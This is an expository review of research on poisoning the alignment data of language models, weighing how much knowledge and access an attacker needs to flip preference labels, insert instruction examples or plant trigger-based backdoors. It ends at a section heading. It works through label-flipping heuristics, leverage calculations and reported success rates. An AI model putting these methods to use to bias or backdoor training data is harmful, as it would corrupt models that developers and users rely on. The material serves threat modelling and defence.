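# How much an attacker must know to bias the data that aligns language models

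## What alignment data is and what an attacker can know about it

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability it gives each possible next token depends on billions of stored numbers, called weights, which are set by training on data. Much of the data teaches the model grammar and facts. Some of it also shapes what the model treats as polite, fair, safe or true, and this portion is the alignment data. It consists of the human ratings and example answers that developers collect for this purpose, along with any ordinary web text that affects the same values. Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants, for instance by favouring one political party or praising one company.

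How much such an attacker must know about the model determines how many people could try. If poisoning requires the weights, only a developer's own staff, thieves, and specialists working on models with public weights could do it. Contract workers, marketing firms and disgruntled users with free accounts could also do it if a batch of votes or some web pages are enough.

Some people have long suspected that the second picture is more realistic. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that people who attack machine-learning systems in practice use simple tactics, while research papers study elaborate algorithmic ones. Gradients are derivatives that show how a small change in an input or a training example would alter the model's behaviour, and computing them ordinarily requires the model's weights. The argument concerns machine-learning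 systems in general (one of the cases is a commercial detector of phishing pages), so it gives a reason to ask whether the same is true of attacks on alignment data, but doesn't settle the question.

### The three kinds of data

Developers train a language model in stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented model, describes a typical sequence: pretraining, two further rounds of base-model training, supervised finetuning on example answers, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning.

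Pretraining text is by far the largest part of the data, with trillions of tokens for a current model. It comes mostly from people who published on the web for their own reasons. Developers crawl the pages, filter them and train the model to predict each token from the ones before it, so each document makes its phrases, and the associations behind them, slightly more probable. An attacker at this stage can write whole documents, but each is one among an enormous number, and later training may override what the model learned from it.

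Instruction examples come next, each a request paired with a good answer. Hired writers, volunteers and users produce some of them, and another model often drafts the answers. The training method hardly changes, since the model still learns to predict tokens, but it now predicts the tokens of the answer given the request. In effect it learns to imitate the examples, and developers train on them because the imitation extends to requests that nobody wrote an example for. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) points out that this stage gives attackers a direct way to poison the model. Many smaller developers download a ready-made collection instead of writing their own examples. Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models and data, hosted more than 100,000 datasets when the review appeared.

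Preference pairs are used last. Each consists of a prompt, two answers and a label marking which answer is better. Usually a model writes the answers and a person supplies the label. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes these people as typically recruited over the internet through a marketplace such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific, or employed by an outsourcing company. Chat products also collect votes from their own users. The label carries one bit of information, which sets the direction in which training adjusts the model but supplies no text for the model to copy.

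### From a rater's choice to a trained model

The usual way to turn such choices into training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. First the developer trains a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number, the reward r. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, describes it as typically a small network set on top of the last layer of a pretrained language model. The link between rewards and human choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

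P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here P(A over B) is the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B. The formula assumes, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, that each item has a hidden strength and that observed choices reflect it noisily. The probability depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. It is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when A's reward is higher by 1, and 88% when it is higher by 2. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible. The developer then has the language model write answers, scores them with the reward model, and changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more frequent.

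The same formula shows how much a false label affects training. Each label pushes the gap between two rewards with a force equal to the probability that the reward model currently gives to the opposite choice. If the gap is 2 in favour of A, a truthful label for A pushes with a force of 0.12, while a false label for B pushes the other way with a force of 0.88, about seven times as hard. False labels therefore have the most leverage on clear-cut pairs, at least at first, and a person can often tell which pairs are clear-cut by reading them. Reviewers are also most likely to notice false labels on these pairs. Wu and colleagues hold that even manual screening cannot reliably identify poisoned labels, because preferences are subjective and there is no correct answer to check against. That seems right for questions of tone or taste, but less so for pairs in which one answer is plainly dangerous.

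Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches a similar end without a separate reward model. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy of its starting point, the reference model, and treats the change itself as a reward:

r(answer) = β × log( new probability of the answer / reference probability of the answer )

The developer chooses the constant β. (The full expression has another term, which depends only on the prompt and cancels when two answers to one prompt are compared.) DPO puts this implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains on the pairs directly. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has so far doubled the probability of A and halved that of B. The gap in implicit reward is then only about 0.14, and the formula gives A a 53% chance of winning, so training on a label that prefers A continues to widen the gap. A flipped label in DPO affects the language model directly,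 with no reward model in between. Another method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), learns from single answers instead of pairs. Each answer is marked good or bad, which is the form of data that thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons produce.

### A small example of poisoning

In a hypothetical case, a developer gathers 20,000 instruction examples, and a marketing agency slips 100 of them in to recommend a client's coffee to people asking about breakfast. The poison budget, meaning how much data the attacker can change, is 100 examples, or 0.5% of the dataset. If the trained model names the coffee in 130 of its answers to 200 new breakfast questions, the attack success rate is 65%.

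That figure has to be compared with how often a model trained on clean data names the brand. If the clean rate is 2%, the poison accounts for nearly all of the figure. If the brand is a household name and the clean rate is 60%, the poison has had no real effect. If the recommendation appears only when the question mentions a certain town, the agency has planted a backdoor, and the name of the town is the trigger. A backdoor is easier to hide because ordinary tests may never include the trigger, but a bias without a trigger reaches every user who asks about the subject.

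Studies report poisoning budgets and success rates in ways that need careful reading. The attacker in *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for poisoned instruction tuning, can insert a few examples but has no control over the base model's weights, the training algorithm or the order of the data. In one typical configuration the budget is 10 examples, which is roughly 1% of the dataset by examples but 1.8% by tokens (about 3,000 out of 171,000), because the poisoned examples are longer than average. The count matters most to the attacker, who has to produce the examples, while the share matters most to a developer who wants to know whether a random check would find one. Success rates vary even more in meaning. Fendley and colleagues define success by the attacker's own measure, which may be graded, so a mildly insulting output can count as half a success. They note that researchers commonly treat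 anything above 90% as a successful attack.

### Knowledge, access, skill and volume

The terms "strong" and "weak" attacker tend to combine four separate things. Knowledge is what the attacker can find out about the model, its data and its training. Access is what the attacker can change, whether labels only, whole answers or whole documents. Skill is the ability to carry out the attack, which can mean programming a large optimisation or just writing a convincing paragraph. Volume is how many items the attacker can get into the data, which depends mostly on money and patience.

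Access to the data and knowledge of the model need not go together. A paid crowdworker who rates answers can falsify labels with almost no skill, but knows nothing about the model and can rate only a limited number of pairs a day. A doctoral student who has downloaded an open model knows its weights exactly and may be able to compute gradients through it, but cannot add anything to anyone's dataset. An experiment that gives its attacker both the student's knowledge and the crowdworker's access represents someone rarer than either, perhaps an insider.

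Several published schemes draw part of this distinction. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) separates an attacker's knowledge from the attacker's capabilities, meaning what the attacker can alter. The taxonomy of attacks from NIST, the US standards agency (2025), does the same, and treats control over labels as a separate capability from control over the rest of a training example. The attacker in Wu and colleagues has the narrowest access, and can flip labels but not change the answers, because whoever runs the survey fixes the answers in advance. Wu and colleagues limit the attacker to B flipped labels and interpret this as an economic limit, since an attacker can create only so many fake accounts or bribe only so many annotators.

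Attackers' skill gets less attention than their knowledge. *Securing Educational LLMs* (2025) is an exception, and rates required skill separately from required knowledge of the model. It rates dataset poisoning low on both, and poisoning at the fine-tuning stage medium on skill but low on knowledge. These ratings are based on judgement rather than experiment. The low knowledge rating for fine-tuning also seems inconsistent with the paper's own remark that fine-tuning attackers need specific knowledge of the programming interface to get past moderation.

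A 2023 survey offers some evidence about how much training data an attacker can control. Grosse and colleagues gave an anonymous questionnaire to 271 people who work with AI in industry and compared their answers with the assumptions in the research literature. All six kinds of attack they examined were possible in practice, but researchers often assumed that attackers had more access than is realistic. Poisoning studies in particular assumed control over too large a fraction of the training data. Grosse and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a company where an outsider can access 1% of the data, and note that most academic attacks require more. The survey left out people who only used tools like ChatGPT, so it describes ordinary industrial models better than those of the few laboratories that build large language models. The concern about unrealistic access still applies to any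 attack that requires control over a large percentage of the data.

### A ladder of knowledge

Knowledge itself comes in degrees. From most to least, an attacker might have:

1. The weights and the full dataset. This attacker can rehearse, by training a private copy on poisoned data, looking at the result and revising. Strictly speaking the victim's final weights do not exist yet, because the victim has still to train on the poison. Knowing the weights therefore has to mean knowing the model from which that training starts.
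2. The architecture and the dataset. The attacker knows how the network is laid out but not the numbers in it, and can train something of the same design. The copy will differ from the victim's model, if only because training usually begins from random values.
3. A surrogate model. The attacker has neither the victim model nor its data, but does have some other model and some similar data, plans the attack on those, and relies on the poison carrying over.
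4. Queries only. The attacker can send prompts and read answers. For poisoning this is slow feedback, since the effect of new data shows only after the developer's next training run.
5. Nothing, except that somebody will collect data. The attacker publishes pages or casts votes and waits.

An attacker on the upper rungs can use a gradient-based attack, which computes the changes to the data that would move the trained model most towards the attacker's goal. Researchers usually pose this as one optimisation problem nested inside another. An attacker on the bottom rung can use only a heuristic attack, which picks or writes the poison by a simple rule.

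Even a heuristic attack can require knowledge. The heuristic attacks of Wu and colleagues flip the labels of the pairs that most resemble the outcome the attacker wants to promote or demote. A person could judge this resemblance by eye, but some versions of the attack measure it using a model's internal representation of the text or the rewards a model assigns, which the attacker needs a model to compute. An experiment therefore has to report both how simple an attack is and how much the attacker must know to carry it out.

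White-box knowledge can also be easier to get than it sounds, because anyone can download an open-weight model. When Fendley and colleagues wrote, the four most popular models on Hugging Face had been downloaded more than 250 million times in total. If a company fine-tunes an open-weight model on data that outsiders can influence, those outsiders can know the starting weights exactly. For a closed model, or the next version of an open one, an attacker can use the downloaded model only as a surrogate.

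Some developers publish the data too. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) lists Olmo, DCLM and FineWeb as projects that disclose their exact sources and share their tools for selecting text. An attacker could study these to improve the odds that a planted page survives selection. The paper leaves it to later work to measure how much this would help.

### Where the usual labels are loose

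Most of the literature reduces all this to two or three terms: white-box for an attacker who knows the system, black-box for one who does not, and sometimes grey-box for those in between. Their definitions vary between works. The definitions below come from two surveys of poisoning, *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) and *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), as well as from NIST and the study of flipped preference labels.

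| Work | White-box attacker knows | Black-box attacker knows |
|---|---|---|
| Cinà and colleagues | Everything about the target system | Part of the data or model, enough to build a surrogate; or only the answers to queries |
| Zhao and colleagues | Architecture, parameters (weights) and training data | No internal details; sends queries and may build a surrogate |
| NIST | Training data, architecture and training settings | Very little or nothing; may be able to send queries |
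| Wu and colleagues | For the model, its architecture; for the data, the whole dataset | For the model, not even the architecture; for the data, a subset that the attacker can also alter |

One author may use "white-box" for an attacker who has the weights, and another for an attacker who knows only the design of the network, so an account of an attack should say which it means. "Black-box" is even less precise, since it can cover the three lowest rungs of the ladder. It can describe both someone who trains a surrogate on similar data, which takes a model, computing power and a good deal of expertise, and someone who posts a web page, which takes none of these. Cinà and colleagues write that attacks using a surrogate are generally called "black-box" although they assume partial knowledge of the data or the model, and that most poisoning attacks in black-box settings up to then had been of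 this kind. Many older demonstrations of "black-box poisoning" therefore show what skilled people can do with a surrogate model and provide little evidence about amateurs.

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, found the label "black-box" applied both to an attacker who knew exactly how the victim's system represented its inputs and to another who had only the raw data. They proposed grading attackers on four scales: knowledge of the features the system uses, knowledge of the learning algorithm, knowledge of the training examples, and leverage, meaning which features the attacker can modify. A malware detector might combine a public architecture with private data, which neither "black-box" nor "white-box" describes. The scheme carries over to language models fairly well, except that secret features matter less when the input is text that everyone can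 read. NIST cites it as a way to sort the grey-box cases. The scheme has no scale for skill, and it handles the number of poisoned items separately, as a constraint on the attacker's budget.

Descriptions of access are just as vague. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes poisoning as "assuming attacker access to the training set". That could mean the attacker can read the whole set, rewrite parts of it, or get a page of their own included in it. Someone who edits a public website before a crawler copies it has only the last kind of access, and may never learn whether the page was used.

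Fendley and colleagues reviewed 65 papers on attacks on language models and recorded 34 traits of each, including the share of data poisoned, whether a human reader would accept the labels, and whether the attacker trained the poisoned model or only supplied the data. They did not record what the attacker knew. They do observe that many papers on data poisoning assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure and can therefore test the attack beforehand. They also found papers that left readers to infer from the experiments whether the attacker knew what task the victim would use the model for, and they ask future authors to state such assumptions explicitly. Without such statements, nobody can use the 65 papers to count how many of the attacks would still work for someone without the model's weights.

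## What theory says about the knowledge an attacker needs

Theoretical work on poisoning usually assumes the attacker knows a great deal and derives the best possible attack. Each formula shows which facts an attacker needs to use it, so this work also helps in judging attackers who know less.

### One optimisation inside another

The attacker chooses the labels, but the victim then trains on them, so the best choice of labels depends on a second optimisation that the attacker does not control. Let δ stand for the label changes (at most B of them), θ for the reward model's weights, and L for the training loss, a measure of how badly the model fits the labels. The attacker's problem is:

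maximise U(θ*(δ)) over δ, where θ*(δ) is the θ that minimises L(θ, δ)

U measures the attacker's success. Wu and colleagues use the target answer's reward minus the average reward of the other answers in the data. To improve U step by step, the attacker needs to know how the trained weights would move if a label changed slightly. At the victim's minimum the gradient of the loss, ∇L, is zero, and it has to stay zero after the change. The direct effect of the new label on the gradient and the effect of the shifted weights must therefore cancel:

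H × dθ/dδ + d(∇L)/dδ = 0, and so dθ/dδ = −H⁻¹ × d(∇L)/dδ

H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss. It describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction around the minimum. In directions where the loss is nearly flat, a small change in the labels moves the weights a long way. Multiplying dθ/dδ by the derivative of U with respect to θ gives the effect of changing each label on the attacker's goal.

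Every term in this calculation depends on the trained weights, and H also sums over the whole dataset. The attacker therefore needs the victim's weights and data, or a surrogate model and similar data to estimate these terms.

### Seven flipped labels

An attacker needs to know much less in a very small case. Suppose raters compared answers A and B to one prompt 20 times and chose A 16 times. If the reward model fits only one number, A's lead over B, the best fit under the Bradley-Terry formula is ln(16/4) = 1.39, which gives A an 80% chance of winning. Flipping six of the votes for A would produce a tie, so the attacker must flip seven to put B ahead. The count is then 9 against 11, which lowers A's lead to ln(9/11) = −0.20 and its chance of winning to 45%.

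The implicit gradient is easy to check here because the Hessian is a single number, 20 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 3.2. One flip should lower the lead by 1/3.2, or 0.31, and the true drop is 0.29. For seven flips the estimate is too high, at 2.19 against a true drop of 1.59, because a gradient is accurate only for small changes. Even a fully informed attacker would have to recompute the gradient as the flips accumulate.

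Seven labels are about 0.016% of a dataset of 42,537 pairs. The attacker had to know which comparisons mattered but did not need the weights, because the lead and the Hessian both follow from the vote counts. Access may be harder to get than this knowledge, since raters do not usually choose which pairs they see. Controlling seven votes out of a particular 20 could take many accounts or a lot of luck.

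A real reward model is a neural network that scores every answer with the same weights, so labels on other prompts also affect A's lead. The example instead gives each pair its own number, which would make the fitted lead infinite if each pair had just one label. With shared weights, truthful labels on similar answers may cancel the effect of the seven flips, or that effect may spread to prompts that nobody tampered with. An attacker who wants to bias everything a model writes about some subject depends on that spread, which vote counts cannot predict.

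### Why the exact calculation fails for large networks

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights, so for a model with 7 billion weights it has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries and is far too large to store, let alone invert. Wu and colleagues tried a standard method that solves the equations approximately without writing out the Hessian, but it either took very long or produced weak attacks. They also shrank the problem by describing each answer with a short list of numbers and attacking a smaller model. For the 7-billion-weight language model in their experiments, they abandoned gradient-based attacks and used only heuristic ones.

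Wu and colleagues' white-box attacker does not know the random values from which the victim's training starts, which adds to the difficulty of the attack. The gradient method therefore averages the attacks computed from several random starts.

The inverse Hessian can be approximated with less computation. The same inverse Hessian appears in influence functions, which researchers use to trace a model's behaviour back to its training data by estimating how an output would change if one training example counted slightly more. *IF-GUIDE* (2025), a method for making models less toxic, uses an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the network's layers as independent so that the Hessian splits into manageable blocks. This makes the estimate feasible for models with billions of weights.

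*Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) uses influence functions in reverse, to compute small edits to training documents that would change a model's behaviour. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, editing 0.2% of the data could compete with inserting openly poisoned examples. The edits also transferred across architectures, which suggests that an attacker can sometimes compute them on a surrogate instead of the victim model. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), the method works reliably only on images, and its effects on language models shrink as training goes on. On this evidence, even an attacker who has a language model's weights still has no dependable way to use them to compute optimal poison.

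### When the trained weights drop out

For some simpler models, an attacker doesn't need the Hessian. A log-linear model describes each prompt and answer by a fixed list of numbers, its features, and learns only how much weight to give each feature. This resembles a language model in which the developer trains only the last layer. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) proved in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* that when such a model trains with DPO, flipping a label shifts the training gradient by a fixed amount, whatever the model has learned so far.

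Flipping a label removes the truthful label's weight and adds the false label's. The two weights sum to 1 whatever the gap between the rewards (0.12 and 0.88 for a gap of 2, 0.5 each for no gap), so the resulting shift is always β times the difference between the two answers' features.

The attacker must then find a set of pairs whose shifts add up to a target. Computing the target requires the features, the whole dataset, the reference model and β, but not the finished model's weights or a trial run of the training. But a language model's features depend on its pretrained weights, which an outsider has only if the developer builds on a public model.

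Finding the right set is also hard, because even deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. Yang and colleagues show that the attack needs at least (g − ε)/(2β) flips, where g is the length of the target and ε is the error the attacker will accept. With β = 0.1, g = 20 and no error allowed, the minimum is 100 flips.

In one test on 50 real comparisons, a greedy method recovered a planted set of seven label flips in about a seventh of a millisecond. However, the experiment used a target chosen to be reachable with those seven flips, which made up 14% of the comparisons. The test shows that the search can be fast when a solution exists, but not how often a solution exists for an attacker's actual goal. Developers can use the same property. A follow-up paper, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang,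 Xu and Lai, 2026), ranks every pair before training by how much damage a flip could do, without knowing which labels are false.

*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) shows roughly how much knowing the features can reduce the number of labels an attacker must flip. If the features are fixed, the labels affect the reward model only through one sum per feature. When a dataset has far more pairs than features, many different sets of flips therefore produce the same reward model, and an attacker who knows the features can search for the set with the fewest flips.

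Kusaka and colleagues started from an existing attack that flips 5% of the labels to make a model's answers longer. They then searched for attacks that have the same effect but flip fewer labels, using three open models with 3,072 to 5,120 features.

| Dataset | Preference pairs | Reduction in flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 160,800 | 20% to 30% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 73,907 | 8% to 13% |
| Social-Reasoning-RLHF | 3,820 | None |

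In the best case, the number of flips fell from about 8,000 to 5,600, but the effect also weakened, with that model's answers growing by 27% instead of 55%. The comparison covers a single attack, but it suggests that an attacker without the features could do about as well by flipping somewhat more labels.

### Comparisons the attacker has not seen

An attacker also doesn't know which answers the reward model will have to score in future. Wu and colleagues proved that under certain conditions this matters little. Their attacker wants a target answer to score at least as high as most answers it will meet later, and uses N answers already in hand as a stand-in for those. It is enough that

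N > (64/ε²) × (2(d + 1) × ln(12/ε) + ln(4/γ))

Then, with probability at least 1 − γ, the best success rate the attacker can reach on the sample is at most ε below the best possible rate against future answers. Here d is the dimension of the class of reward functions, which for a linear reward model is the number of features. The theorem assumes that the sample and the future answers come from the same distribution, so it would not cover a developer who collects ratings on homework questions and deploys the model as a medical adviser.

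For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, the required N is about 700,000 answers for a reward model with only ten features, and about 250 million for one with 4,096 features, as in one of the models Kusaka and colleagues used. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, so attacks may well carry over with far fewer answers. The theorem supports the idea that an attacker can plan with the data available, but its guarantee does not apply to preference datasets of ordinary size. The guarantee also concerns the best possible attack, which the attacker still has to find.

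### Adding pairs instead of flipping them

Some attackers can write new preference pairs. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) asked how many new pairs an attacker needs to force a model into a chosen way of answering, called the target policy. They assume the attacker knows the existing data, the training method and the reference model, and can produce two answers whose features differ by any desired amount. They also assume that rewards are linear in the features and that policies are log-linear.

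For DPO with no existing data, the upper and lower bounds on the number of pairs both have this form, though for different tolerances:

2 × ⌈ λ(D − √ε)² / 0.557 ⌉

D is the distance between the target's parameters and the reference model's, λ is the strength of a penalty that keeps the two close, ε is the tolerance, and the brackets mean rounding up. If λ is 1 and the tolerance is negligible, a target at distance 10 takes 360 pairs and one at distance 20 takes 1,438.

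If the dataset already contains N clean pairs, the lower bound for DPO falls by N, so for a dataset of 160,800 pairs it is usually negative and therefore uninformative. The upper bounds for DPO and RLHF grow roughly in proportion to N. For RLHF, in the simple case of one answer per prompt, the bound is (λR² + 2NR)/0.278, where R is the size of the reward weights that make the target policy optimal. Yang and colleagues cite this work as showing that the attacker needs a number of pairs proportional to the size of the original dataset, but an upper bound shows only that such a number is enough.

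Nika and colleagues also find that the farther the target lies from the reference model, the less exposed DPO is relative to RLHF, because DPO tends to stay closer to its starting point. This comparison too is informative only when D is large or N is small. With λ = 1 and 160,800 clean pairs, D would have to exceed about 210. They consider the condition mild, since attackers usually want something very different from the reference model. That is plausible for an attacker who wants a toxic model, but a model with a slight political slant may lie close to the reference, and in that case the theorem doesn't establish which method is less exposed.

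### A labeller who simply misreports

Labellers may also lie to make the model suit them better, with no wish to sabotage it. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies k labellers who each have their own reward function and may label pairs as if they had a different one. A training method is strategyproof if honest labelling is each labeller's best choice whatever the others do.

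Two existing methods for combining diverse preferences fail this test. With one of them, a single dishonest labeller can in the worst case cut the average benefit to all labellers from nearly the maximum to nearly zero. In the example behind the proof, one person disagrees strongly with the rest and gains great influence over the result by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. The labeller must know which feature to exaggerate, but doesn't need access to the model's weights or gradients. The example is extreme, and the method is meant to combine separate people's interests. Ordinary RLHF fits a single reward model to all the labels, so the other raters' labels would probably reduce the effect of the exaggeration.

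Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method, meaning one that rules out such manipulation altogether, achieves in the worst case at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit, where k is the number of labellers. The proof treats labelling as an election and uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. Under this theorem, a voting rule that nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options, and either kind of rule can serve almost everyone badly.

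One proposed compromise estimates each labeller's reward weights separately and takes the median for each feature, so an extreme report counts no more than a mild one on the same side of the median. Under an extra assumption about which policies are available, the most a labeller can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), for d features and n comparisons per labeller. Some incentive to lie remains, but it becomes small when each labeller labels a lot of varied data.

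### Beyond linear models

All these results except Wu and colleagues' general formulation assume linear rewards or log-linear policies, but developers often train every layer of a language model. In that case, Yang and colleagues can still write down exactly how much a flipped label shifts the DPO gradient, but the shift generally depends on the current weights and changes during training. To calculate it, an attacker would therefore need to know those weights, which the log-linear case did not require.

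Kusaka and colleagues examined reward models whose features change during training. More than one reward model may then fit the poisoned labels equally well, and which one the victim gets can depend on the starting values and the learning algorithm. So they had to weaken their definition of success from producing the target reward model to making it one of the possible outcomes. By that definition, an attack can require very little poisoning in the worst case, but they consider this worst-case estimate too pessimistic for defenders to rely on. Nika and colleagues say it is unclear whether their own attacks are feasible for general models.

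The bounds are also hard to evaluate for an actual language model. Nika and colleagues' bounds depend on the distance between two sets of parameters, but in a deep network very different weights can produce the same behaviour, so a target policy has no single distance from the reference model. Nobody can use these formulas to calculate how many false labels would bias a commercial chatbot.

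## Preference labels flipped with and without access to the model

Experiments can measure some of what the formulas leave open. Researchers attack the same kind of model twice, on the same preference pairs, once with knowledge of the model and once without, and compare the damage. Most of these comparisons date from 2023 to early 2025 and use language models with 7 to 13 billion weights, which are small and old by the standards of late 2026. More recent work has mostly refined the informed attacks. Some researchers have the uninformed attacker follow a simple rule and others have the attacker flip labels at random, so the gains they report are measured against different baselines.

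### Three rules based on resemblance

Wu and colleagues compared a gradient-based attack, built on the implicit gradient, with three simple rules. The attacker picks a target outcome, which could be an answer to a prompt, a product review or a robot's sequence of movements, and wants the reward model to score it either high or low. To promote the target, the attacker looks for pairs in which the losing outcome resembles it and flips those labels, so that things like the target now win. To demote the target, the attacker flips pairs in which the winning outcome resembles it. The rules differ only in how they measure resemblance:

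- Input distance is the straight-line distance between the two outcomes as raw data, for example between the pixels of two game screens.
- Embedding distance is the same calculation on the reward model's internal representation of each outcome.
- Reward difference is the gap between the two outcomes' scores, so answers on unrelated subjects count as close if the reward model scores them alike.

Wu and colleagues say the rules need no information about the model, but the last two require the attacker to first train a similar reward model on all the clean pairs.

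The attacker's task was hard because the target to promote was the outcome that a reward model trained on clean data scored lowest, and the target to demote was the one it scored highest. For promotion, the success rate is the share of other outcomes that the target matches or outscores after poisoning.

### Robots, games and product reviews

The first tests used three simulated robots, with 1,250 preference pairs for each. For the robot called Hopper, promotion succeeded more than 60% of the time with 5% of the labels flipped, and about 90% of the time with 10% flipped. For the other two, it succeeded only just over 50% of the time with 10% flipped. The gradient-based attack was the most effective for all three robots, but most of its advantage came when more labels were flipped. Up to 5%, or about 60 labels, the best simple rule did about as well. In one case a simple rule did better, demoting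 Hopper's best outcome almost every time with 1% of the labels flipped (12 or 13 labels).

A gradient-based attacker who didn't know the victim's architecture did about as well as one who did. The attacker without this knowledge still had all the preference pairs, though, and used a surrogate network with the same number of layers as the victim's, differing mainly in being half as wide. Another version of the attack made a more specific guess about the victim by planning everything from a single pretrained starting point. In that test it did worse than a simple rule, with a success rate close to zero, probably because the victim's training began from different random values.

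The next tests used three Atari games, in which the reward model takes images as input. All the attacks were weaker, and the best reached nearly 50% with 5% of the labels flipped. For promotion, the best gradient-based attack and the best simple rule differed little. For demotion, the simple rules were better in nearly every case. The gradient-based attacker gained nothing from studying the reward model's own representation of the images. The attack worked better when the attacker compressed each image to 20 numbers with a standard statistical method and planned the attack on a small surrogate network.

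The simple rules also varied in effectiveness. Input distance was the best of the three in the game Qbert and the worst in Breakout. Wu and colleagues report the best rule for each setting, but an attacker who cannot test the attack first has to choose a rule in advance and may choose badly. Comparing the best rule with the best gradient method therefore assumes that the uninformed attacker has some knowledge a real one would lack.

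The simple rules had their clearest advantage on product reviews. Wu and colleagues turned Amazon ratings into 4,500 training pairs and trained a small neural network on them. With 1% of the labels flipped (45 pairs), the best rule succeeded 60% to 70% of the time, and with 5% (225 pairs) it always succeeded. The gradient-based attacks were much less effective. The best rule compared reviews using BERT, a language model that anyone can download. The victim's reward model also took BERT's output as its input, and the rule might have picked less effective pairs to flip if the victim had represented the reviews differently.

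With a linear reward model instead of a neural network, the attacker had to flip 10% of the labels rather than 5% for complete success, and the gradient-based attacks did slightly better than the others. This fits the theory fairly well, since the gradient calculation needs fewer approximations for a simple model.

All these attackers could see the whole dataset. For the robots and the Atari games, Wu and colleagues also tested attackers who could see and alter only part of it. Promotion became less successful as that part shrank, but fairly slowly. This suggests that an attacker who controls a few accounts, and sees only the pairs those accounts receive, could still have some success. Wu and colleagues did not repeat the test on product reviews or on a language model.

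### The 0.3% result for a language model

Their most striking result came from LLaMA-7B, an open language model that Meta released in 2023, and a dataset of about 30,000 pairs of answers, each labeled to show which answer was less harmful. Flipping 0.3% of the labels, or about 90, was enough for complete success at both promoting and demoting a target answer.

They then tested the attack in full RLHF, using a randomly chosen target answer that the unpoisoned model gave less than 1% of the time. The trained model gave the target answer 93% of the time with 1% of the labels flipped, 93.5% with 3%, and 99% with 5%. The damage to the reward model therefore carried over almost fully to the language model.

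These results show that the attack can work on a language model, but they give little evidence of how much knowing that model helps an attacker. The researchers ran no gradient-based attack on a network of this size, so the simple rules could not be compared with an attack that uses knowledge of the model. The two rules they report, embedding distance and reward difference, are also the two that require a reward model trained on clean data. To use either, the attacker has to obtain the full dataset and fine-tune a model with 7 billion weights on it. The researchers also ran this experiment only once because it required so much computation, whereas they ran the others five times.

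The dataset probably explains much of the result. It covers a limited number of prompts and responses, so many of its answers are identical. Wu and colleagues cite this as a key reason the attack succeeded, since the attacker can usually find many copies or near-copies of the target and flip the comparisons they lost.

Identical answers have a distance of zero under any of the three rules, so an attacker could find them with an ordinary text search. The attacker may not have needed the clean-trained reward model, although nobody tested this. In a dataset where each answer appears only once, there would be no copies to flip, and flipping 90 labels might achieve much less. The attacker's goal was also narrow. Making a model give one particular answer is a smaller change than making it favour a political party in everything it writes about politics.

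### Choosing the most harmful pairs

Rando and Tramèr (2023) compared carefully chosen flips with random ones in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. They simulated an annotator who plants a backdoor by adding a secret trigger to harmful prompts and labeling the more harmful of two answers as the better one. If the attack works, anyone who knows the trigger can later get harmful answers on any subject. This attacker has more access than the attacker in Wu and colleagues' study, who could change only labels. The experiments used about 42,500 preference pairs from the AI company Anthropic and two sizes of Llama 2, the successor to LLaMA.

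By default, Rando and Tramèr chose the pairs to poison at random. They compared this with what they call an oracle attacker, who has a reward model trained on the clean data and poisons only the pairs with the largest gap between the harmless answer and the harmful one. The oracle's results were very close to those of random selection, although the Bradley-Terry formula gives some reason to expect an advantage, because a false label changes the reward model most when the pair is clear-cut. Poisoning only prompts about murder also worked about as well as random selection.

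One likely reason is that random selection already worked very well. Without poisoning, the reward model scored the safer answer higher about 75% of the time. Poisoning a random 0.5% of the pairs (212) cut this to 44% when the trigger was present. Poisoning 4% cut it to about 30%, and going beyond 5% had little further effect. Every poisoned prompt also contained the same trigger, so the reward model could probably learn to reverse its ranking from almost any set of examples.

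The backdoor was much harder to preserve through the second half of RLHF, in which an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains the language model on the reward model's scores. The attacker does not control those scores. For models with up to 13 billion weights, Rando and Tramèr found that about 5% of the pairs had to be poisoned for the backdoor to survive both halves, or somewhat less if training ran longer or the attack covered a single topic. They compared the oracle with random selection only on the reward model, so the oracle's pairs might have lowered the 5% needed for the final model.

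### Choosing pairs with a clean-trained copy of the model

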